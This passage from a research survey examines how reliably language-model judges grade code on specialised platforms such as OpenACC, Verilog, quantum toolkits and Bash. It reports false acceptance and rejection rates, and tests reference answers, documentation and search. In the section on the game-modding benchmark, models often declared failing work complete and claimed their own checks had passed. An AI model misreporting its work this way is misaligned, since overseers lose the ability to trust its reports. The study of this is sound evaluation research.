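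Faulty and sound updates also looked much alike. CodeBLEU measures how closely code resembles a reference solution, and Qwen's updates had a median score of 0.844 with invented symbols and 0.827 without them. One faulty update scored 0.958.

### Specialised code checked by running it

Hand labels can be wrong, so cases where a program decides what is correct are valuable. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on mods, add-ons that change how a released game works. The 150 tasks cover 12 games, including Minecraft and Stardew Valley. The researchers loaded each finished mod into the real game and ran tests there. The models could read and edit the code but had no access to the game.

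Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 69.0% of the tasks. The seven models made 617 unsuccessful attempts in total. In 70.0% of these, the model submitted its work as complete, and in at least 31.0% it reported that its own checks had passed. The most common faults included calls to interfaces that the game or its modding tools do not provide. Others were mods packaged in a way the game does not accept, and features that worked at first but were not connected to events such as a restart or a player's death.

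The models here were checking their own work, so the result does not measure how well a separate judge would do, and a separate judge might catch more faults. But these models could run commands, which most judges cannot, and they still missed faults that appeared as soon as the game loaded the code.

*QTestBench* (2026) had models write tests for ten tasks in Qiskit, a toolkit for quantum programs, and ran those tests on 119 correct and 80 wrong solutions. The tests rejected only 45% to 60% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-Coder's tests caught the most faulty code, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the most correct code. Writing tests differs from giving verdicts, but both require knowing what the right result looks like, so running code helps little if the model checks for the wrong thing.

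A faulty grading program can also pass wrong code. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) audited QuanBench-117, a set of 117 quantum programming tasks. They found that its grading program loaded the test scripts without running the tests inside them. It passed a deliberately wrong solution and an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 whose circuit was not equivalent to CNOT, a basic two-qubit operation.

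The same audit includes QCoder, a set of 67 quantum tasks that has no tests, so a Claude Sonnet model decides whether each answer passes. Without an independent check, nobody knows how many of the answers it passes are wrong.

Judges of GPU code have done somewhat better. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) used three judges to check code written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. They were right 82% of the time about whether code compiles, 80% about memory access and 73% about whether the numerical results are correct. Each test set had only 30 programs, and the researchers had used the same sets to improve the judges' prompts, though the judges reportedly performed similarly on about 20 new programs. The figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections.

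### Why judges accepted faulty code

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined such errors in more general programming by comparing verdicts on Java and Python functions with test results. The second most common reason for accepting a faulty function, accounting for 32% of cases, was that the judge lacked information about particular objects or other code the function had to use. This resembles the problem of a rare platform, although the missing information here could be specific to one project. Judges were also more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, which would be consistent with a preference for familiar text.

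*DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, comes closest to comparing fluent wrong answers with terse correct ones. It examined 50 errors by its judge. The judge scored 31 completions too high, typically because the code looked plausible but had a bug. It scored the other 19 too low, often because it marked down accurate but terse completions or required more documentation than human graders did. The judge scored relevance and helpfulness and could not run the code.

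That pattern would be expected if judges favoured fluent code, but the sample contains only errors and covers general programming. It therefore cannot show how often the judge was wrong, or whether it relied more on appearance on subjects where it had less knowledge. Judges of specialised code also do not always lean towards acceptance. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that nearly all of twelve current models caught almost every faulty module in Verilog, a hardware description language, while some rejected more than half of the correct ones.

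## Specialised code that judges reject although it is correct

The Verilog result comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026. It is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that judges let faulty specialised code through. Engineers use Verilog to describe digital circuits as units called modules. Before a circuit is manufactured, they simulate each module with a testbench, a program that sends it signals and checks its outputs against the expected ones.

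Mahmud collected 114 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair compile and share a specification, but one passes its testbench and the other fails. Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote 97 of the buggy modules while attempting tasks from VerilogEval, a public benchmark, and engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. Mahmud also checked for false labels, because a module can fail in a simulator for reasons unrelated to its logic. Six of the original 120 pairs were mislabelled in this way, and they accounted for half of the bugs that judges had apparently missed.

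Twelve models judged the remaining 228 modules one at a time, with the specification but no simulator. They returned a verdict of "correct" or "buggy" (or abstained), a confidence level and a short reason.

### Few missed bugs, many false alarms

The last column of the table gives the median number of tokens a judge generated when its verdict was right, including any hidden reasoning.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Verdicts right | Median tokens |
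|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 97.4% | 555 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 97.4% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 903 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 93.4% | 431 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 384 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 91.7% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 90.8% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 83.8% | 70 |
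| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 71.9% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 69.7% | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 66.2% | 29 |

Eleven of the twelve judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules but rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct ones. Altogether, the twelve judges rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times.

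The five judges that wrote fewer than 100 tokens had the five highest false rejection rates. Some of them also reported very high confidence. Gemma 4 reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, although about a fifth of them were wrong.

### Why judges rejected correct modules

Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes. Sometimes the judge misapplied a Verilog rule or invented a requirement that was not in the specification, such as a particular delay or reset style. It also treated legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a later extension of Verilog, as errors.

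One rejected module multiplies two four-bit numbers much as people do on paper. For every 1 in the second number, it makes a copy of the first number shifted left by the matching number of places. The disputed line is:

`assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;`

Here `mul_a` is four bits wide and `temp[i]` is eight. Suppose `mul_a` is 1011, or 11 in decimal, and `i` is 3. The shifted copy should be 1011000, or 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with a confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that Verilog would cut the result to four bits. That would leave 1000, or 8, and the multiplication would be wrong.

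In an assignment, Verilog widens the operand to the width of the destination before it calculates the shift, so the result keeps all its bits. The objection would hold if Verilog calculated the shift at the width of `mul_a`. As with the `map` clause in OpenACC, a judge has to know the rule and cannot work it out by thinking about multiplication.

Twelve of the 325 false rejections, including one of Claude Haiku 5.5's two, were reasonable given the specification. These came from one module that all twelve judges rejected. Its specification contains a Karnaugh map, a grid that gives the output for each combination of inputs. The module disagrees with the map in one cell but still passed the testbench, so it was counted as correct.

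### The bugs judges missed, and those they caught by accident

Judges found it harder to detect bugs that models had written than bugs that a program had injected into correct code. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 designs, with twelve judges giving 504 verdicts on each kind. The judges missed the model-written bug in 28 verdicts and the injected bug in 9. Mahmud suggests that an injected bug changes one visible token, while a model's bug sits in code "generated to look right". This fits the suspicion that plausible errors deceive judges, but the judges still missed model-written bugs in only 5.6% of verdicts.

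A judge that rejects most code will also reject most buggy code, whether or not it has found the bug. Mahmud therefore had two other models check the reasons behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts against the correct module and the simulator's output. About 94% of the reasons named the real defect. The two models flagged 50 reasons for naming a nonexistent defect, and a human check upheld 48 of these.

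In one such case, the specification required everything in the circuit to change on the rising edge of the clock, but the module's reset took effect immediately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 correctly rejected the module, but for the wrong reason. Neither mentioned the reset, and both cited the way the module declared an output, which is legal in SystemVerilog. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated the declaration as legal but accepted the module because it missed the reset error, the only bug it missed in the test.

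Such accidents explain only a small part of the low false acceptance rates. GPT-4.1 rejected 98.2% of the buggy modules and gave the right reason for 90.4% of them. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 73.7% and giving the right reason for 41.2%.

### Judges reject correct Python too

False rejection is also common in Python, the language that models probably know best. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed three models correct solutions to short Python problems and asked whether each met its requirement. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions when asked only for a yes or no, 22.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

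Their larger study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added a buggy version of each program to measure both kinds of error. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the most detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 35.9% to 87.9% and lowered its false acceptance rate from 3.7% to nearly zero.

The reasons for false rejections resemble those in Verilog. Of 4,190 explanations, 48.2% were based on a supposed logical error, often without an example that would show it, and 14.1% on an invented requirement. The false rejection rates are unstable, however. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval was 47.6% in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

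The November 2026 replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, suggests that the original rates were also too high. It used the same programs and prompts with six newer models. The released checking code for MBPP defined its tests without running them, so every program that loaded passed. Many programs labelled correct were faulty, and judges' rejections of them had been counted as errors.

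The table shows how the false rejection rate changes with newer models and better labels.

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels audited with stronger tests, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed programs also checked against their requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

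The figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because the search for faulty labels focused on programs that judges had rejected. Richer prompts still increased false rejection in every row, but by far less than in the original study. Stronger models also rejected fewer correct programs. With the richest prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus rejected 3.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

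In the Verilog test, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, compared with 16.3% of the correct Python and Java programs when it was asked for a verdict and an explanation. The comparison is rough because the tasks, settings and label quality all differed, so it does not prove that Haiku judges Verilog better. But it gives no sign that false rejection is limited to specialised code.

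With the verdict-only prompt, the judges in the replication rejected 5.5% of the HumanEval programs in Python and 14.5% of their Java translations. This appears to give more support to the idea that the programming language matters, but part of the gap exists because many of the Java programs were wrongly labelled correct and had real faults, such as numbers that overflowed.

### Reason before verdict

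In the Verilog test, the judge had to give its verdict before its reason. A model generates text in order, so a reason that follows the verdict cannot affect it. Mahmud tested the effect of this order on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, and separately varied whether the prompt asked for a short reason or a step-by-step check of the circuit. The table gives the average accuracy of the three judges.

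| Type of reason | Verdict first | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Short reason | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Step-by-step check | 72.2% | 86.7% |

Asking for a step-by-step check helped only if the check came before the verdict. When the verdict came first, the explanation after it sometimes showed that the verdict was wrong. Gemma 4 called one module correct, but its explanation then showed that the circuit computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. The twelve judges produced 15 such contradictions, and putting the reason first resolved all of them.

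As they became more accurate, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini also became more lenient. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, false acceptance rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Gemma 4's false rejection rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, and it accepted no more buggy modules than before. Judges that already reasoned at length changed little.

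The order of the verdict and explanation may also explain why richer prompts worsened judgments of Python code. Jin and Chen asked for a yes or no first, and their richest prompt requested an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no. The judge could not use the explanation to reach its verdict, but it had already read the instructions for handling a fault, which may have suggested that there was one.

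In Jin and Chen's first study, one alternative prompt had the judge describe what the program should do, then what it does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions, up from 52.4%. The experiment included no buggy programs, so some of the gain could come from the judge being more lenient.

Reasoning first does not always help. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had three small models check factual claims, and compared reasoning before the verdict with giving the verdict first. With reasoning first, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for two models and fell by 1.5 for the third. A judge with room to reason can trace a signal through a circuit, but more reasoning probably will not supply a rule of the language that it never learned.

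Repeated sampling did not help either. Mahmud had three judges assess each module five times, with some randomness in their answers, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five verdicts agreed for about 93% of the modules. A judge that misapplies the width rule is likely to do so every time.

### Whether Verilog counts as poorly represented

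These results count against the claim about fluent answers only if the judges lacked knowledge of Verilog. Strong models evidently know a good deal of it. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 solved 85.9% of the problems in the second version of VerilogEval at the first attempt, and 73.2% of those in ResBench, a set of more realistic designs. It did so even though Verilog is poorly represented by one measure they give, since the available collections of Verilog code are orders of magnitude smaller than those for general-purpose languages.

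*RTLReviewBench* also draws most of its modules from VerilogEval, whose solutions may be in the judges' training text. The judges did better on those modules than on the newer ones from another source, but the newer modules were also longer. Mahmud kept only modules that compile, which excludes most code with invented names. The remaining bugs concern logic and timing, and a judge can find many of them by comparing the module with its specification.

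It also matters that Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote the buggy code. These models are weak by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics that judges catch weak models' errors much more easily than strong models' errors. Although Verilog is less familiar than Python to most models, this benchmark is therefore a mild test of what happens when a judge lacks knowledge. It is weak evidence about platforms such as IBM's COBOL systems, where many of the rules are undocumented.

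A harder test produced worse results in both directions. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 78 design tasks from Nvidia's CVDP benchmark. Four models each wrote five modules for every task and then judged all the modules.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.2% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3% | 86.1% |
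| Qwen 3 Coder | 1.1% | 93.9% |

The model gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both Verilog studies, accepted 1.8% of the buggy modules in Mahmud's test and 20.2% here. The studies differed in their tasks, their prompts and who wrote the code, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. Still, the low false acceptance rates in *RTLReviewBench* do not hold for Verilog in general.

How often the judges accepted code also depended on which model had written it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 47.9% of the wrong modules by gpt-oss-120b but only 10.5% of those by Qwen 3 Coder. It also accepted more of gpt-oss-120b's correct modules, 78.3% against 49.5%. The two models' code passed the tests about equally often, so a difference in quality cannot explain why the judge favoured gpt-oss-120b.

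The judge may have favoured gpt-oss-120b's Verilog because of how it is written. Alvanaki and colleagues did not vary the style of the code, and that model's modules may simply be easier to follow. However, Yang and colleagues report that judges can give different verdicts on modules that behave identically in the same tests. Both findings suggest that the form of specialised code affects its grade.

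### Strict judges and forced choices

The OpenACC study found a judge that passed nearly everything, while the Verilog study found judges that rejected a great deal. Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when a judge's leniency is considered separately from its ability to tell correct code from wrong code. A simple measure of that ability is the share of correct code the judge accepts minus the share of wrong code it accepts.

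In the first *LLM4VV* study, the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong files that contained OpenACC differed by only two percentage points. Qwen 3 Coder accepted 6.1% of the correct CVDP modules and 1.1% of the wrong ones, a difference of five points. Neither judge could tell good code from bad, but the first was lenient and Qwen 3 Coder was strict. GPT-4.1 accepted 41.2% of the correct modules in *RTLReviewBench* and 1.8% of the buggy ones, so it could tell them apart much better but was still too strict.

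These rates are measured, but the claim that missing knowledge narrows the difference is an inference. The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues supports it. Missing knowledge alone does not determine whether the judge accepts too much or too little.

The prompt can make a judge more likely to reject code, an effect Jin and Chen measured directly in Python. The prompt in *RTLReviewBench* is also weighted towards rejection, since it includes an instruction not to assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct but no warning against rejecting correct code. Nobody has tested the prompt without that instruction.

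A judge told to look for faults may also treat anything unfamiliar as a fault. The rejections of legal SystemVerilog fit this explanation, as does Tileria and colleagues' finding that GPT-5-mini reported real API calls in Android code as invented. The rejections are well documented, but no study has measured whether the rejected constructs are unfamiliar to the judges, for example by their perplexity. A judge might also reject a familiar construct because it has learned something false about it.

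*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread disagreement between single and pairwise grading of the same answers. A high false rejection rate in single grading is therefore not enough to tell which of two answers the same judge would choose.

Mahmud also showed the judges both modules of each pair, in both orders, and let them choose one, declare a tie or answer "neither". GPT-4.1 did better this way, picking the correct module in both orders in 62.3% of pairs. It had classified both modules correctly in only 40.4% of pairs when it saw them separately.

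When GPT-5.4 failed to recognise the correct module, it usually rejected both. It picked the correct module in 179 of 228 comparisons, answered "neither" in 43, and preferred the buggy module or declared a tie in at most six. Llama 3.3 70B answered "neither" only 16 times, and declared a tie or picked the buggy module in 64 comparisons.

Many pairwise prompts require the judge to pick a winner. In those 43 comparisons, GPT-5.4 would then have had to choose between two modules that it considered wrong. Familiar or polished wording could have influenced its choice, but the experiment did not test a forced choice.

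## What reference answers, documentation and program checks change

A reference answer, the platform's documentation or a program check can supply a fact that the judge may lack, such as that OpenACC has no `map` clause. A different prompt can make the judge stricter or more lenient, but it does not supply that fact. The judge still has to compare two texts when it is given a reference answer, and find and apply the relevant rule when it is given documentation. If a compiler can detect an error, no judge is needed to find it.

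### Adding a reference answer

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, measured the effect of a reference answer in three languages. They first tested each judge model's knowledge of the task it was grading. Then they compared its verdicts with and without the reference, and varied where the reference appeared in the prompt.

Without a reference answer, the judges tended to give wrong answers credit. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotators, who had graded a subset of the answers. Where the reversal rate was that high, the verdicts without a reference were very unreliable. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them.

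Judges are similarly lenient when they score responses without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models this way on responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone.

An expert's reference also helped most of the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested on finance questions the judges themselves had failed. In the OpenACC example, a reference consisting of the `copy` line would let even a judge with no knowledge of OpenACC detect that the fluent answer uses a different clause. But to decide whether `map` is an error or another valid way to move the array, the judge would have to either rely on the reference or apply the OpenACC rule itself.

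### When the reference contradicts the judge

Judges do not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thirteen judges. Each question had a true reference, a deliberately false one, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference, which made four combinations of reference and candidate. The judge's task was to grade against the reference it was given, so the right verdict depended only on whether the candidate matched that reference.

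There were two main kinds of false reference. A random one was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible one was closer to the truth, such as saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes".

The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. The first figure in each cell is for the true reference and the second for the false one.

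| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% / 49.8% | 99.1% / 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% / 56.7% | 98.7% / 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% / 36.2% | 92.0% / 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% / 49.3% | 91.7% / 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B (thinking) | 99.0% / 85.2% | 99.2% / 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% / 95.3% | 99.4% / 98.1% |

Most of GPT-4o's errors were false rejections. It accepted only 14.0% of candidate answers that repeated a random reference, but 60.5% when the reference was false but plausible.

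SciQ produced the largest losses of the four datasets, probably because its facts are stable and models have learned them well. GPT-5 did far better than the older judges and lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset.

The researchers tried several prompts on GPT-4o. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random references, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss to 17.8 points with plausible references, and a majority vote over several such attempts reduced it to 11.8. With random references, however, reasoning raised the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference with its own knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt did not consistently help.

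A correct reference is more likely to contradict the answer a judge would give without it when the API is rare, because the judge may apply the rules of a more familiar platform. One might therefore infer from the experiment that judges will disregard references for rare APIs, where references are most needed.

Two of its other results make that less likely. Judges ignored the false reference more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and less often when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. The researchers suggest that a judge defers to the reference when its own beliefs are weak. A judge's beliefs about a rare API are probably weak.

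Lee and colleagues also selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. So a true reference that contradicted the judge's mistaken answer did not make accuracy collapse the way a false reference did when the judge knew the right answer. Some of these disagreements were slight, though, such as "secularism" versus "separationism".

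The risk is probably greatest for a rare platform closely related to a well-known one, where the judge can be confident but wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on code. A test could pair the correct `copy` reference with some candidates that use `copy` and others that use `map`, then compare judges that accept `map` when given no reference with judges that don't.

### Correct answers that the reference omits

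A judge may also follow a reference too closely. OpenACC offers more than one way to copy an array. For example, a programmer can put the `copy` clause on a separate `data` directive around the loop. A judge that treats the one-line reference as the only solution would reject that version.

False rejections of this kind are common in question answering. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that a judge with reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted only 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the list of reference answers was incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared human graders with a judge that had the official answers. Its figures imply that the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. The judge sometimes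 rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found with two tasks that the effect of a reference answer depends on how many answers are acceptable. In the first task, each question had a single correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it also had background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of the background knowledge. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from simple matching, since a correct candidate answer repeats it.

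In the second task, the judge looked for errors in summaries of news articles. With the article in its prompt, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. With a good human-written summary added, it wrongly flagged 70%. The judge apparently treated a statement's absence from the human-written summary as evidence of error, even though a good summary can leave out true statements and the judge could have checked the article. The test covers one judge and one collection of summaries.

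Technical questions fall between these two tasks. Only a few OpenACC clauses copy an array to a GPU and back, but a whole program can be written correctly in many ways. The more correct answers a question allows, the more technical knowledge a judge needs to recognise that a different solution is equivalent to the reference. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, found that smaller open judges failed to recognise answers with the same meaning as the reference. A judge with little knowledge of OpenACC may similarly fail to recognise that a `data` directive does the same job as the code in the reference.

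In the single-answer task, a judge given the question and the candidate answer, but no written reference, flagged 54% of the correct answers. When the researchers also removed the question, the judge flagged 20%. The question may have led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that, as the mathematics judges did on hard questions. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

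### Documentation and web search

Documentation avoids some of these problems because it gives the rules that every valid answer must follow. A list of the clauses that OpenACC accepts on a `parallel` directive would exclude `map` but still allow a separate `data` directive. The judge still has to find the list, recognise that it applies, and check the code against it.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much source material helps judges, using 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A large gain is unsurprising because the document defines the right verdict. However, the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and even the best judge without the document did much worse than the weakest judge with it.

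A judge can work from short excerpts instead of a whole manual. In another test, a judge given only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. These detection rates come from a generous rule for matching complaints to errors, but the comparison resembles the CloudAPIBench result, where a short list of parameters gave most of the benefit of the full documentation.

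If the judge had to cite the OpenACC documentation, it would have to find a line that permits or excludes `map`. It would have to do the same if it objected to `copy`.

Retrieved facts can also make up for gaps in a reference. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a short note compiled from Wikipedia. They tested it on 998 new answers to trivia questions and had people check the facts in 400 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references took an average of 0.161 to 0.198 off the score of a correct answer, while FactForm took off 0.082. FactForm gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, about the same as the most lenient of those judges. It also used a structured grading form, so the facts alone may not explain all of the improvement.

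The search program saw the question but not the answer. This matters because a search based on the fluent OpenACC answer would probably look for `map(tofrom:` and return OpenMP pages, which would all confirm that the clause exists. A search for how to copy an array in OpenACC is more likely to return the right specification.

### Searching only when unsure

Searching for every answer takes time and can bring in irrelevant pages. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, designed a judge that searches only if it is unsure of its first verdict. The rule uses two limits, t₁ and t₂:

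- If the uncertainty of the first verdict is at most t₁, keep that verdict.
- Otherwise, search the web and judge again. If the new uncertainty is at most t₂, keep the second verdict.
- Otherwise, give no verdict and leave the answer to a person.

The researchers choose the limits using questions whose correct verdicts they already know. Suppose a pair of limits keeps 200 verdicts, 30 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 15%, but the true rate could be higher because the sample is small. A standard statistical bound gives, with 95% confidence, a maximum true rate of just under 20%, so these limits would meet a 20% target. Among the pairs that meet the target, the researchers pick the one that keeps the most verdicts. Trying many pairs weakens the guarantee, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

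In tests on four sets of general-knowledge questions, with judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the method kept to the target error rate and gave verdicts on considerably more answers than a judge that always or never searched. With a target error rate of 20%, the largest judge handled about 45% of one set without a search.

The guarantee applies only to questions like those used to set the limits, so it would not cover OpenACC if a developer set them on general trivia. The judge must also have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it were highly confident that `map` belongs in OpenACC, it would keep its first verdict and never receive the specification. Gemma 4's misplaced confidence in the Verilog test shows that this risk is real.

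### When the page is wrong or out of date

Kumar and colleagues also gave a judge a document of similar length that belonged to a different question. The judge then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without a document and 7.5 with the right one. It also found more of the real errors, 76.1% compared with 60.7% without a document, but mainly because it flagged more text overall. Adding ten irrelevant pages to the right document did much less harm, lowering the detection rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

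No comparable experiment appears to have tested judges with documentation for the wrong version of a platform. Such documentation could do more damage than an unrelated page, because it looks relevant and is mostly correct. Outdated documentation would lead a judge to reject a recent feature, and documentation that is too new would lead it to accept a feature that the user's version lacks. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a judge made the first kind of error by relying on an outdated reference list. It gave a correct answer a score of 0, although the retrieved note supported the answer.

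A prompt should therefore state the platform's version, and the search should cover only that version's pages. The documentation may still be incomplete. Jouini found that some limits on AWS settings appear in the service's error messages but not in the Terraform provider's documentation. For instance, a password for one type of database user must have 16 to 128 characters. A judge given all the documentation could still pass a file that breaks this rule.

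### Grading instructions written by experts

An expert can also write down what a good answer must contain, or which faults should make it fail. This helps if the judge has learned a rule but gives it too little weight, as may have happened with the answers about ketogenic diets.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on 166 answers by adding or removing the question, the source and a list of what counts as an error. The source accounted for the entire 32.2-percentage-point gain in errors found. The list removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer but did not help the judge find more errors. The researchers chose this analysis after a planned one had failed to confirm their prediction, so the results are tentative. They suggest that general criteria stop a judge from inventing requirements, but that finding errors requires specific facts.

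For OpenACC, a general criterion such as "check that every clause is valid" gives the judge no information about which clauses are valid. "Fail any answer that uses a clause outside this list", followed by the list, provides that information and makes one invalid clause enough to fail an answer.

How much weight a judge gives an error can matter as much as whether it detects the error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language-model judges graded answers to a Thai bar examination by assigning each to a tier in the marking instructions. One answer left out the provision that decided the case. All three judges detected the omission, but they placed the answer in the tier for a correct result with acceptable reasoning and gave it 5.5 or 6. Three human examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The instructions brought the judges' marks close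 together where the examiners disagreed widely, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that their marks were right.

Using several judges does not solve this if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one grading model made on medical answers. Three language models repeated its verdict in 55.8% of cases, about twice the 27.5% that independent errors would produce. Across the benchmarks in the study, the median verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers identified that judge after seeing the results.

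Before relying on instructions or a reference, a developer can test the judge with answers whose quality is known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German public law exams, has its judges grade three controls for each case. One is the reference solution, another is the reference solution to a different case, and the third only repeats the facts. The second control is especially useful for detecting a preference for fluent text because it is expert writing that answers the wrong question. For a question about OpenACC, the equivalent control would be an excellent explanation of OpenMP.

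### A judge that compares descriptions of Bash code

Another approach is for the judge to work out what the code does before deciding whether it is right. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025) describes such a judge, developed at IBM to check scripts that repair faults in computer systems. The scripts are written in Bash, a language for giving commands to Linux and similar systems. Tests for them take a lot of work to build because a script's result can depend on the state of the machine when it runs.

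The judge first lists the functions that the task requires. Without a reference solution, it then describes what the script does and checks that the description includes every required function and nothing that the task doesn't require. The second check can reveal an unwanted action, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep. A variant translates the script into pseudocode, a plain outline of its logic, and compares that with the requirements.

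The researchers applied both methods to scripts that an IBM model wrote for 150 tasks and compared the verdicts with the results of running the scripts. A separate program, ShellCheck, had already checked the syntax. The judge agreed with the test results up to 8% more often than an earlier judging method. Its feedback also helped models repair their own scripts in most cases. On one set of 50 tasks, Llama 3.3 70B solved 52% at first and 76% after feedback.

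Vo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the judge describing the code correctly. This is a serious weakness for a rare platform. Asked what `#pragma acc parallel loop map(tofrom: y[0:n])` does, a judge would probably reply that it copies the array to the GPU, runs the loop in parallel and copies the array back. That is what the line appears to mean and what the user wanted, so the judge would accept the code, but an OpenACC compiler would reject it.

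Bash is a widely used language, so the results are weak evidence about less common ones. The method should work best when the judge knows what each command does but might overlook a step.

### Checks that require no opinion

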